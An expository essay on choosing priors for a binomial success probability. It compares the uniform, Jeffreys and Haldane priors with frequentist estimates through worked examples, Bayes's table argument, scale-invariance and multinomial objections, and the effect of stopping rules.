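# Uniform and other priors for a proportion, and how their estimates compare with frequentist ones

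## Estimating a success probability from counts

Many practical problems involve estimating an unknown proportion, such as the share of voters who back a candidate, the share of premature babies who survive, or the chance that a bent coin lands heads. The usual method is to run a series of trials, each ending in success or failure, and use the number of successes to estimate p, the probability of success on each trial.

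Statisticians estimate a success probability p from counts in two main ways. Frequentists treat p as a fixed, unknown number. They use "probability" only for how often things happen in repeated trials, and they judge an estimation method by how it would perform over repeated use on new data. Bayesians also use probability to describe uncertainty about p itself. They start with a prior, a probability distribution for p before seeing the data, and update it to a posterior, the distribution after seeing the data. A Bayesian with no particular information about p still has to choose a prior. The usual first candidate is the uniform prior, which gives every value of p between 0 and 1 the same density.

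### The likelihood and the sample proportion

Suppose there are n trials, that they are independent of one another, and that p is the same for all of them. Let x be the number of successes. Any particular sequence with x successes and n−x failures has probability p^x (1−p)^(n−x), because the probabilities of independent events multiply. Several sequences share the same count, and multiplying by their number, C(n, x), gives the binomial formula:

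P(x successes) = C(n, x) p^x (1−p)^(n−x)

For a fixed p, the binomial formula gives the probability of each possible count x. The likelihood is the same formula with x fixed at the observed count and p allowed to vary, so it gives the probability of the observed data as a function of p. The factor C(n, x) does not depend on p, so for most purposes the likelihood can be written as p^x (1−p)^(n−x).

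If each trial succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of exactly 7 successes in 10 trials is 120p⁷(1−p)³, because 120 sequences have that count. This probability is 0.117 at p = 0.5, 0.267 at p = 0.7 and 0.057 at p = 0.9. The maximum likelihood estimate is the value of p that makes the observed data most probable. For x successes in n trials, the logarithm of the likelihood is x log p + (n−x) log(1−p), apart from a constant. Its slope is x/p − (n−x)/(1−p), which is zero when p = x/n. The maximum likelihood estimate is therefore the sample proportion, here 0.700.

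R. A. Fisher (1922) worked through this case in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, partly to distinguish his method from the Bayesian one. Edwards (1997), in *What Did Fisher Mean by "Inverse Probability" in 1912–1922?*, dates the method to 1912 and its present name to 1922. Fisher insisted that a likelihood is not a probability for p. In the example, the area under the likelihood curve between 0 and 1 is 1/11, not 1, so the curve is not a distribution for p as it stands. Fisher concluded that a sample alone gives no information "about the probability that p should lie between any named values". Calculating such a probability requires a prior.

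### Bayes' theorem and the Beta family

Bayes' theorem, applied to p, says that

posterior density = prior density × likelihood ÷ constant

where the constant is whatever number makes the total area under the posterior equal to 1. In principle the prior can have any shape. In practice people mostly take it from the Beta family, because the arithmetic then becomes trivial. Beta(a, b) is the distribution on 0 to 1 with density proportional to p^(a−1) (1−p)^(b−1). Multiply that by the likelihood and the exponents add:

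p^(a−1) (1−p)^(b−1) × p^x (1−p)^(n−x) = p^(a+x−1) (1−p)^(b+n−x−1)

The right-hand side is proportional to a Beta(a+x, b+n−x) density, and since every density must have area 1, this also determines the constant. A Beta(a, b) prior therefore becomes a Beta(a+x, b+n−x) posterior, with the number of successes added to the first parameter and the number of failures added to the second.

*The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model*, a chapter of the open textbook *Bayes Rules!*, works through an election example. Thirty earlier polls put a candidate's support at around 45%, and a Beta(45, 55) prior matches their average and spread. A new poll then finds 30 supporters among 50 voters. The posterior is Beta(75, 75), whose mean of 0.50 lies between the 0.45 from the old polls and the 0.60 from the new poll alone.

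The mean of a Beta(a, b) distribution is a/(a+b), so the posterior mean for p is

(a + x) / (a + b + n)

This is the proportion of successes someone would compute after adding a imaginary successes and b imaginary failures to the real data. For that reason a and b go by the name of pseudo-counts. They need not be whole numbers. Cook (2026), in *Posterior mean*, rearranges the formula into a weighted average:

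posterior mean = [(a+b) × prior mean + n × (x/n)] / [(a+b) + n]

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean a/(a+b) and the sample proportion x/n. The prior mean has weight a+b, which acts as the prior's effective sample size, and the sample proportion has weight n. In the election example the weights are 100 and 50, so the posterior mean is twice as close to the old polls as to the new one. As n grows with the prior fixed, the prior mean's share of the total weight approaches zero and the posterior mean approaches x/n.

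It is easy to miscount the imaginary trials in a beta prior, because the count depends on which prior you start from. In his university lecture slides *Binomial data*, Patrick Breheny notes that a Beta(7, 5) prior is exactly the posterior you would get by starting from a uniform prior and seeing 6 successes and 4 failures. That is ten trials, but the effective sample size is 12, because the uniform prior is Beta(1, 1) and already contains one pseudo-success and one pseudo-failure.

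### Turning a posterior into a single estimate

A posterior is a curve, but people usually want a single number. Three common summaries are the posterior mean, the posterior median (the point with half the probability on each side) and the posterior mode (the peak of the curve). They can be far apart. For example, *The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model* uses a Beta(1, 10) distribution for a psychologist's opinion about the proportion of people who would obey an order to give a severe electric shock. Its mode is 0, its median is about 0.067 and its mean is about 0.091.

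Which estimate to report depends on how serious different errors are. A loss function assigns each error a number for how serious it is, and the natural choice is the estimate with the smallest expected loss under the posterior.

- Squared error, (estimate − p)², leads to the mean. The expected loss equals the posterior variance plus the squared distance between the estimate and the posterior mean, and only the second part is under anyone's control.
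- Absolute error, |estimate − p|, leads to the median. If more than half of the probability lies to one side of the estimate, moving it a little toward that side lowers the expected loss.
- All-or-nothing loss leads to the mode, at least in the limit. Here the loss is 0 if the estimate falls within some tiny distance of p and 1 otherwise, and as that distance shrinks the best estimate moves to the peak.

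Squared error is the conventional loss function, so "the Bayes estimate" often means the posterior mean. MIT's *Some Further Notes on Bayesian Statistics* (2015) uses the term this way for the uniform prior, where the formula above becomes (x+1)/(n+2).

### How frequentists grade an estimate

Frequentist criteria measure how an estimate would behave over repeated samples from the same p, which none of those loss calculations does. The criteria apply to any rule for turning data into a number, including one derived from a Bayesian calculation.

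The bias of an estimate is its average value over repeated samples minus the true p. Jerzy Neyman, who built the theory of confidence intervals, required an unbiased estimate to have zero bias for every value of p. The sample proportion is unbiased because the average number of successes in n trials is np.

An estimate can be unbiased and still be unreasonable. In an example from the MIT notes, someone runs trials until the first success and records how many it took. The only unbiased estimate of p for that experiment is 1 if the first trial succeeds and 0 otherwise. If the first success came on the second trial, the estimate would be 0, which means success is impossible, even though one has occurred.

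Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true p over repeated samples. It equals the variance of the estimate plus the square of its bias, so adding a little bias reduces the error if it lowers the variance by more than the squared bias. The sample proportion has zero bias, so its mean squared error is its variance, p(1−p)/n. With p = 0.7 and n = 10, this is 0.021, and its square root gives a typical error of about 0.145.

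The mean squared error of an estimate depends on the true p. For example, if p is 0.6, always estimating 0.5, whatever the data, has a mean squared error of 0.010, while the sample proportion from 10 trials has 0.024. If p is 0.9, the errors are 0.160 for always estimating 0.5 and 0.009 for the sample proportion. A claim that one estimate is more accurate than another therefore has to include the values of p for which it holds.

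### Two kinds of interval

A point estimate doesn't show how far off it might be, so Bayesians and frequentists also report intervals. The two kinds of interval look similar but mean different things.

A credible interval is a range of values that contains a stated share of the posterior probability. Breheny uses records from Johns Hopkins in which 31 of 39 babies born at 25 weeks survived at least six months. With a uniform prior, the central 90% credible interval runs from 0.668 to 0.877, leaving 5% of the posterior on each side. Given the prior, the survival probability has a 90% chance of lying in that range. The 90% highest-density interval, which contains the values with the highest posterior density, runs from 0.678 to 0.885 and is the shortest interval that contains 90% of the posterior.

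The confidence level of an interval describes the procedure that produced it. In Neyman's construction, the statistician fixes in advance a rule that turns any possible data into a lower and an upper limit. Whatever the true p, the limits must contain it in at least a stated share of repeated samples, say 95%. Neyman asked for exactly the stated share, but counts move in whole steps, so this is generally impossible without adding artificial randomness. Once the data have given limits of, say, 0.4 and 0.9, the true p is a constant that either lies between them or doesn't, so 95% is not the probability that it does. Neyman compared the statistician to the owner of a roulette bank, who knows how often the bank wins in the long run but can't tell how the gamblers have bet from where the ball stopped.

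Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the computed interval contains the true p. It is easy to compute for counts because there are few possible intervals. Ten trials, for example, can produce only 11 values of x, and so only 11 intervals. The coverage at a given p is the sum of the binomial probabilities of the counts whose intervals contain p. The same calculation shows whether a 95% credible interval contains the true p in 95% of repeated samples, which its definition does not guarantee at any given p.

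### Three priors and one data set

Three members of the Beta family account for most of the argument over which prior to use when there is little to go on.

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), has a flat density and is also called the Bayes-Laplace prior. *Reference prior for the binomial likelihood* traces the name to Thomas Bayes, who argued for the prior in a 1763 paper, and Pierre-Simon Laplace, who used it in 1774.

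The Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), has density proportional to 1/√(p(1−p)). Harold Jeffreys derived it from a rule designed to give the same answer on every scale of measurement. The density is lowest at p = 1/2 and rises without limit toward 0 and 1, but the area under it is finite.

The Haldane prior is the limiting case Beta(0, 0), with density proportional to 1/(p(1−p)). It is flat on the scale of the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). On the scale of p, it is U-shaped and rises so steeply near 0 and 1 that the area under it is infinite. It is therefore improper, meaning that no constant can scale it into a probability distribution. The posterior is still a proper distribution as long as the data include at least one success and one failure.

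With 7 successes in 10 trials, the update rule gives the following.

| Prior | Pseudo-counts (successes, failures) | Posterior | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1, 1 | Beta(8, 4) | 8/12 = 0.667 |
| Jeffreys | 1/2, 1/2 | Beta(7.5, 3.5) | 7.5/11 = 0.682 |
| Haldane | 0, 0 | Beta(7, 3) | 7/10 = 0.700 |

The uniform, Jeffreys and Haldane priors are all symmetric around one half, and their posterior means differ only because the priors have different effective sample sizes. Each posterior mean is a weighted average of one half and the sample proportion. With 10 observations, the sample proportion has weight 10, and one half has weight 2 under the uniform prior, 1 under the Jeffreys prior and 0 under the Haldane prior.

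These numbers don't quite fit the common claim that the uniform prior adds no information and so gives the frequentist answer. Textbooks tend to claim only that the results are similar. CUSO's *Bayes I*, teaching material from a network of Swiss universities, says that reference priors, which are meant as a neutral default, give results "similar to those of good frequentist methods". Breheny likewise finds the conclusions from a uniform prior similar in many ways to the frequentist ones, and for the 39 babies the posterior mean of 0.780 is close to the sample proportion of 0.795. Allen Downey, who writes textbooks on Bayesian methods, rejects the equivalence outright: "The results are not the same as frequentist methods, ever."

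For 7 successes in 10 trials, the frequentist estimate of the success probability p is 0.700, and the posterior mean under the uniform prior is 0.667. The difference is small compared with the standard error of 0.145, but it is not due to rounding. The Haldane prior, which is far from flat in p, gives a posterior mean of 0.700. The popular claim that a uniform prior gives the frequentist answer may still hold for another summary of the posterior, such as its mode, though Fisher called the likeness between a maximum likelihood estimate and a posterior mode "quite superficial".

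## Arguments for a uniform prior

The case for the uniform prior begins with Thomas Bayes's *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* (1763), which his friend Richard Price sent to the Royal Society after Bayes's death. Bayes wanted to find the chance that an event's probability lies between any two given values, knowing only how many times the event had happened and failed to happen. This requires a prior as well as data, and Bayes based his prior on a thought experiment about a table.

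### Bayes's table and the rule of succession

The table is square and level, and a ball thrown onto it is equally likely to stop on any two patches of equal area. Someone throws a first ball and draws a line through the point where it stops, parallel to the left-hand edge, then throws a second ball n times. A throw is a success if the second ball stops to the left of the line. If the line is a fraction p of the way across from the left, each throw succeeds with probability p. The first ball was equally likely to stop anywhere across the table, so p has a uniform distribution. A person in the next room who hears only the numbers of successes and failures should therefore start from a uniform prior.

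Frequentists can accept all of this because the first throw is a chance event with a known distribution. The argument becomes controversial only when no such event determines the proportion.

The table also gives a quick proof of the rule of succession, under which the next trial after x successes in n trials succeeds with probability (x+1)/(n+2). This equals the posterior mean under the uniform prior, because the next trial succeeds with probability p. The proof only requires counting balls, whereas the usual one evaluates an integral.

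One ball fixed the line, n balls came from the trials so far, and one more is for the next trial. The positions of these n+2 balls are independent draws from the same uniform distribution, so every left-to-right order is equally likely. The first n+1 balls leave n+2 gaps, including those at the two ends of the table, and the last ball is equally likely to land in any of them. If x balls are to the left of the line, x+1 of the gaps are on that side, so the probability that the next trial is a success is (x+1)/(n+2).

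On any particular table the gaps have different widths, so someone who could see the balls would not give each gap the same chance. The person in the next room knows only the counts, and the gaps are equally likely when averaged over all the arrangements that fit those counts. For 7 successes in 10 trials there are 11 balls and 12 gaps, with 8 gaps on the success side, so the probability that the next trial is a success is 8/12 = 0.667. The formula adds one success and one failure because each side of the line has one more gap than balls.

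### From the table to any unknown probability

Most unknown probabilities, such as the survival rate of babies born at 25 weeks, aren't set by a ball thrown on a table, so using a uniform prior for them needs a further reason. According to Price's letter, Bayes first took it as a rule that p is equally likely to lie in any two intervals of equal length, but then worried that some readers would find this postulate unreasonable. So he proved his results only for the table, and gave his reasons for extending them in a separate note, which he called a scholium. The textbook *Bayesian Statistics* suggests that these doubts were partly why he never published the essay.

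In a memoir of 1774, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an urn with infinitely many white and black tickets in an unknown proportion. He treated every proportion as equally likely and found that, after x white tickets in n draws, the chance that the next ticket is white is (x+1)/(n+2). His reasoning rests on the principle of indifference, also known as the principle of insufficient reason. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) states that if k hypotheses exclude one another and cover every possibility, and there is no special reason to prefer any, each should get probability 1/k. For a quantity that varies continuously over a bounded range, the principle extends to a uniform density. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015) write in *Overall Objective Priors* that Laplace's approach dominated statistical practice for over 100 years.

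The argument is weakest when it extends the principle of indifference to continuous quantities. For a finite list of hypotheses, the principle gives a definite answer once people agree on the list, and relabelling the items doesn't change it. A continuous p has no such list, so one person can cut the range from 0 to 1 into ten pieces of equal length in p, and another can cut it into ten pieces of equal length in p². Giving each piece the same probability then leads to different probabilities for p in the two cases.

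### Equal probability for every count

Bayes's scholium avoids this step by starting from the number of successes, which people can observe. Bayes wrote that if he knew nothing about an event beforehand, he had no reason to think it should "rather happen any one possible number of times than another". Ten trials have 11 possible counts, from 0 to 10, so each count should have probability 1/11.

On Bayes's table, the ball that fixes the line is equally likely to be in any position from left to right among the n+1 balls. The number of successes is the number of balls to its left, so every count from 0 to n has probability 1/(n+1). Since an unknown event gives the same probabilities for the counts, Bayes concluded that the same rule applies to both the event and the table.

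The uniform prior is the only prior for which the probability that all n trials succeed is 1/(n+1) for every n. This probability is the average of pⁿ over the prior, so the average of p must be 1/2, the average of p² must be 1/3, and so on. These averages are the moments of the prior, and on a bounded interval the full set of moments determines the distribution. The uniform distribution has these moments, so no other distribution can.

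Treating all counts of successes as equally likely implies a uniform prior only if it holds for every number of trials n. For example, a prior that gives probability one half to p = 0.211 and one half to p = 0.789 (more exactly, 1/2 ± 1/√12) is far from uniform, yet it makes all counts equally likely for one, two or three trials. It first fails at four trials, where two successes have probability 1/6 instead of 1/5.

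With two trials, the Jeffreys prior gives probabilities of 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8 to zero, one and two successes, whereas the uniform prior gives 1/3 to each. The chance that the two trials agree is therefore 3/4 under the Jeffreys prior and 2/3 under the uniform prior. Bayes's argument makes it easier to consider whether 3/4 is too high for someone with no information, because the argument concerns results rather than densities. *Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* (2023) chooses the uniform prior because it makes all counts equally probable. The paper's method for comparing hypotheses includes a correction that depends on the probabilities of the counts, and the paper describes equal probabilities as the natural choice.

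Bayes's argument is about predictions before any data. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *Posterior Predictive Arguments in Favor of the Bayes-Laplace Prior*, extended it to predictions after data. Suppose x successes have occurred in n trials, and let y be the number of successes in the next m. Under the uniform prior,

P(y, given x) = (n+1)/(n+m+1) × C(n, x) C(m, y) / C(n+m, x+y)

The part with the three C's is a hypergeometric probability. If all n+m trials together contain x+y successes, and every order is equally likely, it is the chance that exactly x of the successes fall in the first n trials. This chance doesn't depend on p or on a prior. The factor in front is the same for every y, so under the uniform prior the probability of each y is proportional to the chance of the observed x given a total of x+y successes. Any other prior multiplies that chance by a weight that is larger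 for some totals than for others.

Suppose 10 trials give 7 successes. The hypergeometric probabilities of that result are 0.152, 0.485 and 0.545 if the next two trials give zero, one and two successes respectively. Multiplying these by 11/13 gives the predictions for the next two trials under the uniform prior, which are 0.128, 0.410 and 0.462. Under the Jeffreys prior the predictions are 0.119, 0.398 and 0.483. The formula is appealing, but I would not count it as independent evidence for the uniform prior, because giving equal weights to the possible numbers of successes in n+m trials is Bayes's assumption applied to a longer run.

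### The maximum-entropy argument

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a finite list of outcomes with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, it is the sum of the terms −qᵢ log qᵢ, and it is largest when all outcomes are equally likely. The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed choosing the distribution with the most entropy among those that fit what is known. He argued that any other choice would add information that nobody has.

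For a density f(p) on 0 to 1, the analogous formula is −∫ f(p) log f(p) dp. The uniform density has an entropy of 0, and every other density has negative entropy. The entropy of the Jeffreys prior, for example, is log(π/4), or about −0.24. If p is known only to lie between 0 and 1, the principle therefore selects the uniform prior.

The standard criticism of the maximum-entropy argument is that it assumes p is the right scale. If p² replaces p as the variable, the entropy integral changes, and the density that maximizes it is flat in p² instead. On the log-odds scale there is no maximum, because a density can always spread further along an infinite line. To fix this, Jaynes replaced log f with log(f/m), where m is a reference density that represents complete ignorance. This makes the answer the same on every scale, but with no other constraints the answer is m itself, so the prior is uniform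 in p only if m was chosen to be uniform in p.

### Flat on one scale, curved on another

The principle of indifference depends on scale in the same way, and Berger and his co-authors call this the main criticism of Laplace's approach. Fisher made this criticism in 1922, pointing out that p is only one way of measuring a probability and that an angle θ defined by sin θ = 2p − 1 would do just as well. A prior that is flat in θ is now called the Jeffreys prior.

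The quantity p² is just as natural as p, since it is the probability that two given trials both succeed. Someone who knows nothing about p presumably knows nothing about p² either. But a prior flat in p gives a probability of 1/2 that p is below 0.5, while a prior flat in p² gives 1/4. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, makes the same point with the square root of p. For 7 successes in 10 trials, a flat prior on each scale gives the following.

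| Scale on which the prior is flat | Density in p, up to a constant | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| √p | 1/√p | 7.5/11.5 = 0.652 |
| p | 1 | 8/12 = 0.667 |
| Fisher's angle θ | 1/√(p(1−p)) | 7.5/11 = 0.682 |
| p² | p | 9/13 = 0.692 |
| log-odds | 1/(p(1−p)) | 7/10 = 0.700 |

The estimates differ by at most 0.048, about a third of the standard error of 0.145, so for these data the objection weakens the justification for the uniform prior more than it changes the estimate. The uniform prior may still be a sensible choice, but knowing nothing about p is not enough reason to choose it over other priors. On the log-odds scale, the uniform prior is a bell-shaped curve centred on even odds, with 46% of its probability between −1 and 1 (p between 0.27 and 0.73).

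Defenders of the uniform prior can reply with Bayes's scholium. Seven successes in ten trials is the same observation whether people describe the unknown by p, p² or the log-odds. Anyone who gives every possible number of successes the same probability, for any number of trials, must use the prior that is flat in p. In log-odds, this prior is a bell-shaped curve, but it gives the same predictions.

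The reply is even simpler for a finite population. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) considers N items, of which an unknown number R are successes, and gives each value R = 0, 1, ..., N probability 1/(N+1). Since R is a whole number, squaring it only relabels the N+1 possibilities and leaves their probabilities unchanged. As N grows, the distribution of the proportion R/N approaches the uniform prior. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) says this choice of prior for R "does not require much of a discussion".

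The reply answers the objection about scale, but I don't think it settles the matter. It replaces indifference about p with indifference about counts, and counts aren't the only observable thing to be indifferent about. Ten trials have 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures. If all the sequences are equally likely, then p is certainly 1/2 and the next trial has an even chance of success whatever has happened so far, so nobody with that prior could learn anything from the data. Bayes's prior gives the single sequence of ten successes a probability of 1/11, and each of the 120 sequences with seven successes a probability of 1/1,320. Someone who expects past trials to be informative about future ones therefore has a good reason to prefer counts to sequences, but that expectation is already a belief about the trials.

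Equal probabilities also depend on the design of the experiment. If trials continue until the first success, the outcome is the number of trials, which can be any positive whole number. No prior can make infinitely many outcomes equally likely. Under the uniform prior, the probabilities of needing one, two and three trials are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. The argument therefore works only for experiments with a fixed number of trials.

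A third difficulty is that a uniform prior can leave a general law improbable even after many confirming observations. Suppose a population contains 10,000 ravens and a biologist has seen 100, all of them black. With a uniform prior on the number of black ravens, the probability that every raven in the population is black is (100+1)/(10,000+1), or about 1%. For an infinite population it is zero, however many black ravens the biologist sees. Hutter objects that this contradicts scientific practice, since people confidently accept such generalisations after observing a tiny fraction of the cases. The probability is so low because the uniform prior makes "all of them" no more likely than any other exact number.

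One solution is to give p = 1 a positive prior probability. If half the prior probability goes there and the other half is uniform, the posterior probability of p = 1 after n successes and no failures is (n+1)/(n+2), which is 0.990 for n = 100. A single failure rules out p = 1 and restores the posterior that the uniform prior would have given. In *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference* (2024), Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, who defended the uniform prior in 2009, propose their own version. They credit Jeffreys with recognising more than 100 years ago that such a prior probability might be needed when all trials agree. However, this prior no longer makes all counts equally probable. Ten successes in ten trials have a prior probability of 0.545 under the half-and-half version, compared with 1/11 under the uniform prior.

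### Dividing the outcomes differently

The estimate from a uniform prior also depends on how many categories the outcomes are divided into. Suppose that 7 of 10 voters back candidate A. If the categories are "A" and "not A", the uniform prior gives A an estimated share of 8/12 = 0.667. If the pollster instead divides "not A" into two rivals, B and C, a uniform prior over all possible combinations of the three shares adds one imaginary voter for each candidate. The estimate for A is then 8/13 = 0.615 with the same data.

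The reason is that a uniform prior over the three shares isn't uniform for A's share alone. For A it is Beta(1, 2), whose density 2(1−p) falls steadily from 2 to 0 and whose mean is 1/3. Hutter gives a similar example in which an observer records ravens as black, white or coloured instead of black or not black.

Assigning equal probability to every possible count doesn't help here, because the assumption changes with the number of categories recorded. Ten voters can divide among three candidates in 66 ways, and the uniform prior gives each division a probability of 1/66. Candidate A gets no votes in 11 of those divisions and all ten votes in only one, so these results have probabilities of 1/6 and 1/66. If only "A" and "not A" were recorded, both results would have a probability of 1/11.

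With m categories the estimate for A is (7+1)/(10+m), which falls to 0.40 for m = 10 and to 0.07 for m = 100. One can always add categories that nobody has observed, and so make the estimate as small as one likes. *Covariant priors and model uncertainty* (2015) calls the corresponding problem for the Jeffreys prior the "multinomial paradox".

When two categories merge, their pseudo-counts add. Hutter concludes that only pseudo-counts of zero, as in the Haldane prior, treat all categories alike under every possible grouping. But with that prior, a run of successes with no failures makes the predicted probability of success on the next trial 1, which Hutter finds unacceptably overconfident. In practice, someone has to decide which division of the outcomes matters. This is easy when the outcome is whether a baby survives, and harder when it is how someone votes or what colour a bird is.

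The problem is severe when there are many more categories than observations. Berger and his co-authors consider a table with 1,000 categories and three observations, two in one category and one in another. The Jeffreys prior adds 1/2 to each category, so the two categories with data get a combined estimate of 4/503, or 0.8%, even though they contain every observation. The uniform prior is "even worse", since it adds 1 to each category, and by the same calculation the combined estimate is 5/1003, or 0.5%.

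Berger and colleagues propose adding 1/m to each of the m categories, so that the prior always has the weight of one observation in total. The two categories with data then get estimates of about 0.5 and 0.25, and each of the others gets 1/4,000. To arrive at 1/m, they started with the posterior they would recommend if only one category were of interest, Beta(x+1/2, n−x+1/2), and looked for the single pseudo-count whose posteriors are closest to it on average. The best value was about 0.8/m in examples with between 10 and 1,000 categories, which they treat as close enough to 1/m. The idea was not entirely new, as *Learning optimal Bayesian prior probabilities from data* (2021) lists 1/m as an established choice under the name of Perks.

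Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, argues that this proposal is inadequate when some categories have zero counts, and that there is no need to abandon the uniform prior, which Jeffreys had proposed for several categories. In the 1,000-category table, for example, the 1/m rule gives any category with no observations a Beta(0.001, 3.999) posterior. Its mean of 1/4,000 looks reasonable, but after only three observations it gives a probability of about 98% that the category's true share is below one in ten billion.

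For 7 successes in 10 trials, the number of categories matters much less under the 1/m rule. The estimate is 7.5/11 = 0.682 with two categories and 7.33/11 = 0.667 with three, and it stays above 7/11 = 0.636 however many there are. With two categories, the rule sets each pseudo-count to 1/2, which gives the Jeffreys prior rather than the uniform one.

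## The Jeffreys and Haldane priors, and what each is built to do

Berger, Bernardo and Sun write in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism* that in the 1930s the British scientist Harold Jeffreys looked for a rule that would avoid the uniform prior's dependence on scale. His rule bases the prior on how precisely the experiment can measure p at each possible value.

### Fisher information and the Jeffreys rule

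The slope of the log-likelihood at p is x/p − (n−x)/(1−p), which simplifies to (x − np)/(p(1−p)). If p is the true value, this slope is zero on average, because the average number of successes is np. In a single sample it usually differs from zero, and the Fisher information I(p) is the average of its square over repeated samples. It is large where a small change in p makes a big difference to the probability of the data. The variance of x is np(1−p), so

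I(p) = np(1−p) / [p(1−p)]² = n / (p(1−p))

Berger and his co-authors instead define the Fisher information as the average curvature of the log-likelihood. For counts this is n/p + n/(1−p), which is the same quantity. For 10 trials, I(p) is 40 at p = 0.5 and 111 at p = 0.9.

The Jeffreys rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which is n/(p(1−p)) for n trials. The factor √n doesn't depend on p, so the density is proportional to 1/√(p(1−p)). The area under this curve is π, so dividing by π gives the Beta(1/2, 1/2) density.

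Since the Fisher information is 1 divided by the variance of the sample proportion, the Jeffreys density is highest where the standard error is smallest. With 1,000 trials, the standard error is 0.016 at p = 0.5 and 0.003 at p = 0.01, so 0.50 is hard to tell from 0.51, while 0.01 is fairly easy to tell from 0.02. The uniform prior gives both ranges a probability of 1%, but the Jeffreys prior gives 0.6% to the range from 0.50 to 0.51 and 2.7% to the range from 0.01 to 0.02. The Jeffreys prior also gives 20% to values below 0.1 and 20% to values above 0.9.

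### Why the rule gives the same prior on every scale

Let φ be any other scale for p, such as p² or the log-odds. By the chain rule, the slope of the log-likelihood in φ is the slope in p multiplied by dp/dφ. The Fisher information is an average squared slope, so

I(φ) = I(p) × (dp/dφ)²

and therefore √I(φ) = √I(p) × |dp/dφ|. The factor |dp/dφ| is also what converts a density in p into a density in φ. Someone who applies the Jeffreys rule directly to φ therefore gets the same prior as someone who applies it to p and then converts the result.

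For example, the Jeffreys prior gives a probability of 1/2 that p is below 0.5. Applying Jeffreys' rule to p² instead also gives 1/2 for the equivalent statement that p² is below 0.25. A flat prior gives this statement a probability of 1/2 if it is flat in p, but 1/4 if it is flat in p².

The Jeffreys density changes shape from scale to scale. On the log-odds scale, dp/dφ is p(1−p), so the Fisher information is np(1−p) and the density is proportional to √(p(1−p)). This density peaks at even odds, where the density in p is lowest. Both densities give the same probability to any given range of proportions.

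The Jeffreys density is flat in the angle θ that Fisher used in 1922, where sin θ = 2p − 1 and θ runs from −π/2 to π/2. Since dp/dθ equals √(p(1−p)), the Fisher information is n for every θ. An experiment therefore measures θ about equally well everywhere, with a standard error of roughly 1/√n. Brümmer (2011), in *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio*, describes the Jeffreys prior as flat in this sense. This is a reason to prefer the angle to other scales, but it is based on the precision of the experiment, not on which values of p are plausible.

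### Maximizing what the data can teach

Bernardo (2005), in *Reference Analysis*, reaches the Jeffreys prior from a different starting point, by looking for the prior that leaves the most to learn from the data. He measures this by the expected information from an experiment, which is the average of log(posterior density / prior density) over the prior and the data it predicts. This equals the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posterior. A prior concentrated on one value leaves nothing to learn, so its expected information is zero.

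Maximizing this quantity for a fixed amount of data gives strange priors. For a single trial, the maximizing prior puts probability 1/2 on each of p = 0 and p = 1, because one trial then reveals p exactly. Berger and colleagues note that for finite samples the maximizing prior typically puts all its probability on a set of separate points, which changes with the sample size. Bernardo therefore imagines repeating the experiment k times and lets k grow without limit. He calls the resulting quantity the missing information, and the prior that maximizes it is the reference prior.

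When k is large, the posterior is close to a normal curve with standard deviation 1/√(k I(p)). The entropy of a normal curve is the logarithm of its standard deviation plus a constant. For a prior density f(p), the expected information is therefore approximately

constant + ½ log k + average of log(√I(p) / f(p))

where the average is over the prior. The average of a logarithm can't exceed the logarithm of the average. Here the average of √I(p)/f(p) is the area under √I(p), which doesn't depend on f. The expected information reaches its upper limit only when the ratio √I(p)/f(p) is constant, so f must be proportional to √I(p), as in the Jeffreys rule.

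The Jeffreys rule and the reference prior method can give different priors in models with several unknowns. Consonni, Fouskakis and colleagues (2018), in *Prior Distributions for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, name the Jeffreys rule's potentially poor performance in such models as a main motive for reference priors. For a single success probability, the two methods give the same prior. The Jeffreys prior also has a frequentist justification, because its one-sided credible intervals have close to their stated coverage in large samples.

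### The prior depends on when the experiment stops

So far the number of trials has been fixed in advance. Suppose instead that a researcher continues until the r-th success. The Fisher information is then the information from one trial multiplied by the expected number of trials, as Sun and Berger (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*, show for stopping rules in general. The expected number of trials is r/p, so

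I(p) = (r/p) × 1/(p(1−p)) = r / (p²(1−p))

and the Jeffreys prior is proportional to p^(−1) (1−p)^(−1/2), or Beta(0, 1/2). It gives more weight to small values of p than before, because the experiment runs longer when successes are rare and so measures small values more precisely. The area under this curve is infinite, but the posterior is always proper, since the experiment can't end without a success.

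The same counts can then lead to different posteriors. Suppose 7 of 10 trials succeed. If the researcher planned to run 10 trials, the posterior is Beta(7.5, 3.5), with mean 0.682. If the plan was to stop at the seventh success, the posterior is Beta(7, 3.5), with mean 0.667. If the plan was to stop at the third failure, the posterior is Beta(7.5, 3), with mean 0.714. The relative gap can be larger when successes are few. For one success in 10 trials, the mean is 0.136 if the number of trials was fixed and 0.095 if the researcher planned to stop at the first success.

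The objection is that the plan for stopping the trials shouldn't affect conclusions about p. The probability of the data is 120p⁷(1−p)³ if the researcher planned 10 trials and 84p⁷(1−p)³ if the researcher planned to stop at the seventh success. These likelihoods differ only by a constant factor. According to the likelihood principle, all the evidence the data provide about p is in the likelihood, so anyone with a fixed prior should reach the same posterior in both cases. A practical problem is that the Jeffreys rule doesn't determine a prior if nobody recorded why the trials stopped.

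Under the uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(8, 4) whatever the stopping plan was. Geisser (1984), in *On Prior Distributions for Binary Trials*, prefers the uniform prior. He starts from prediction, choosing a reasonable prior for the observable results of a series of trials, and derives the prior for p from that. He finds the result more compelling than priors designed for p itself. His approach is close to Bayes's own reasoning about counts, and the resulting prior can stay the same when the stopping plan changes.

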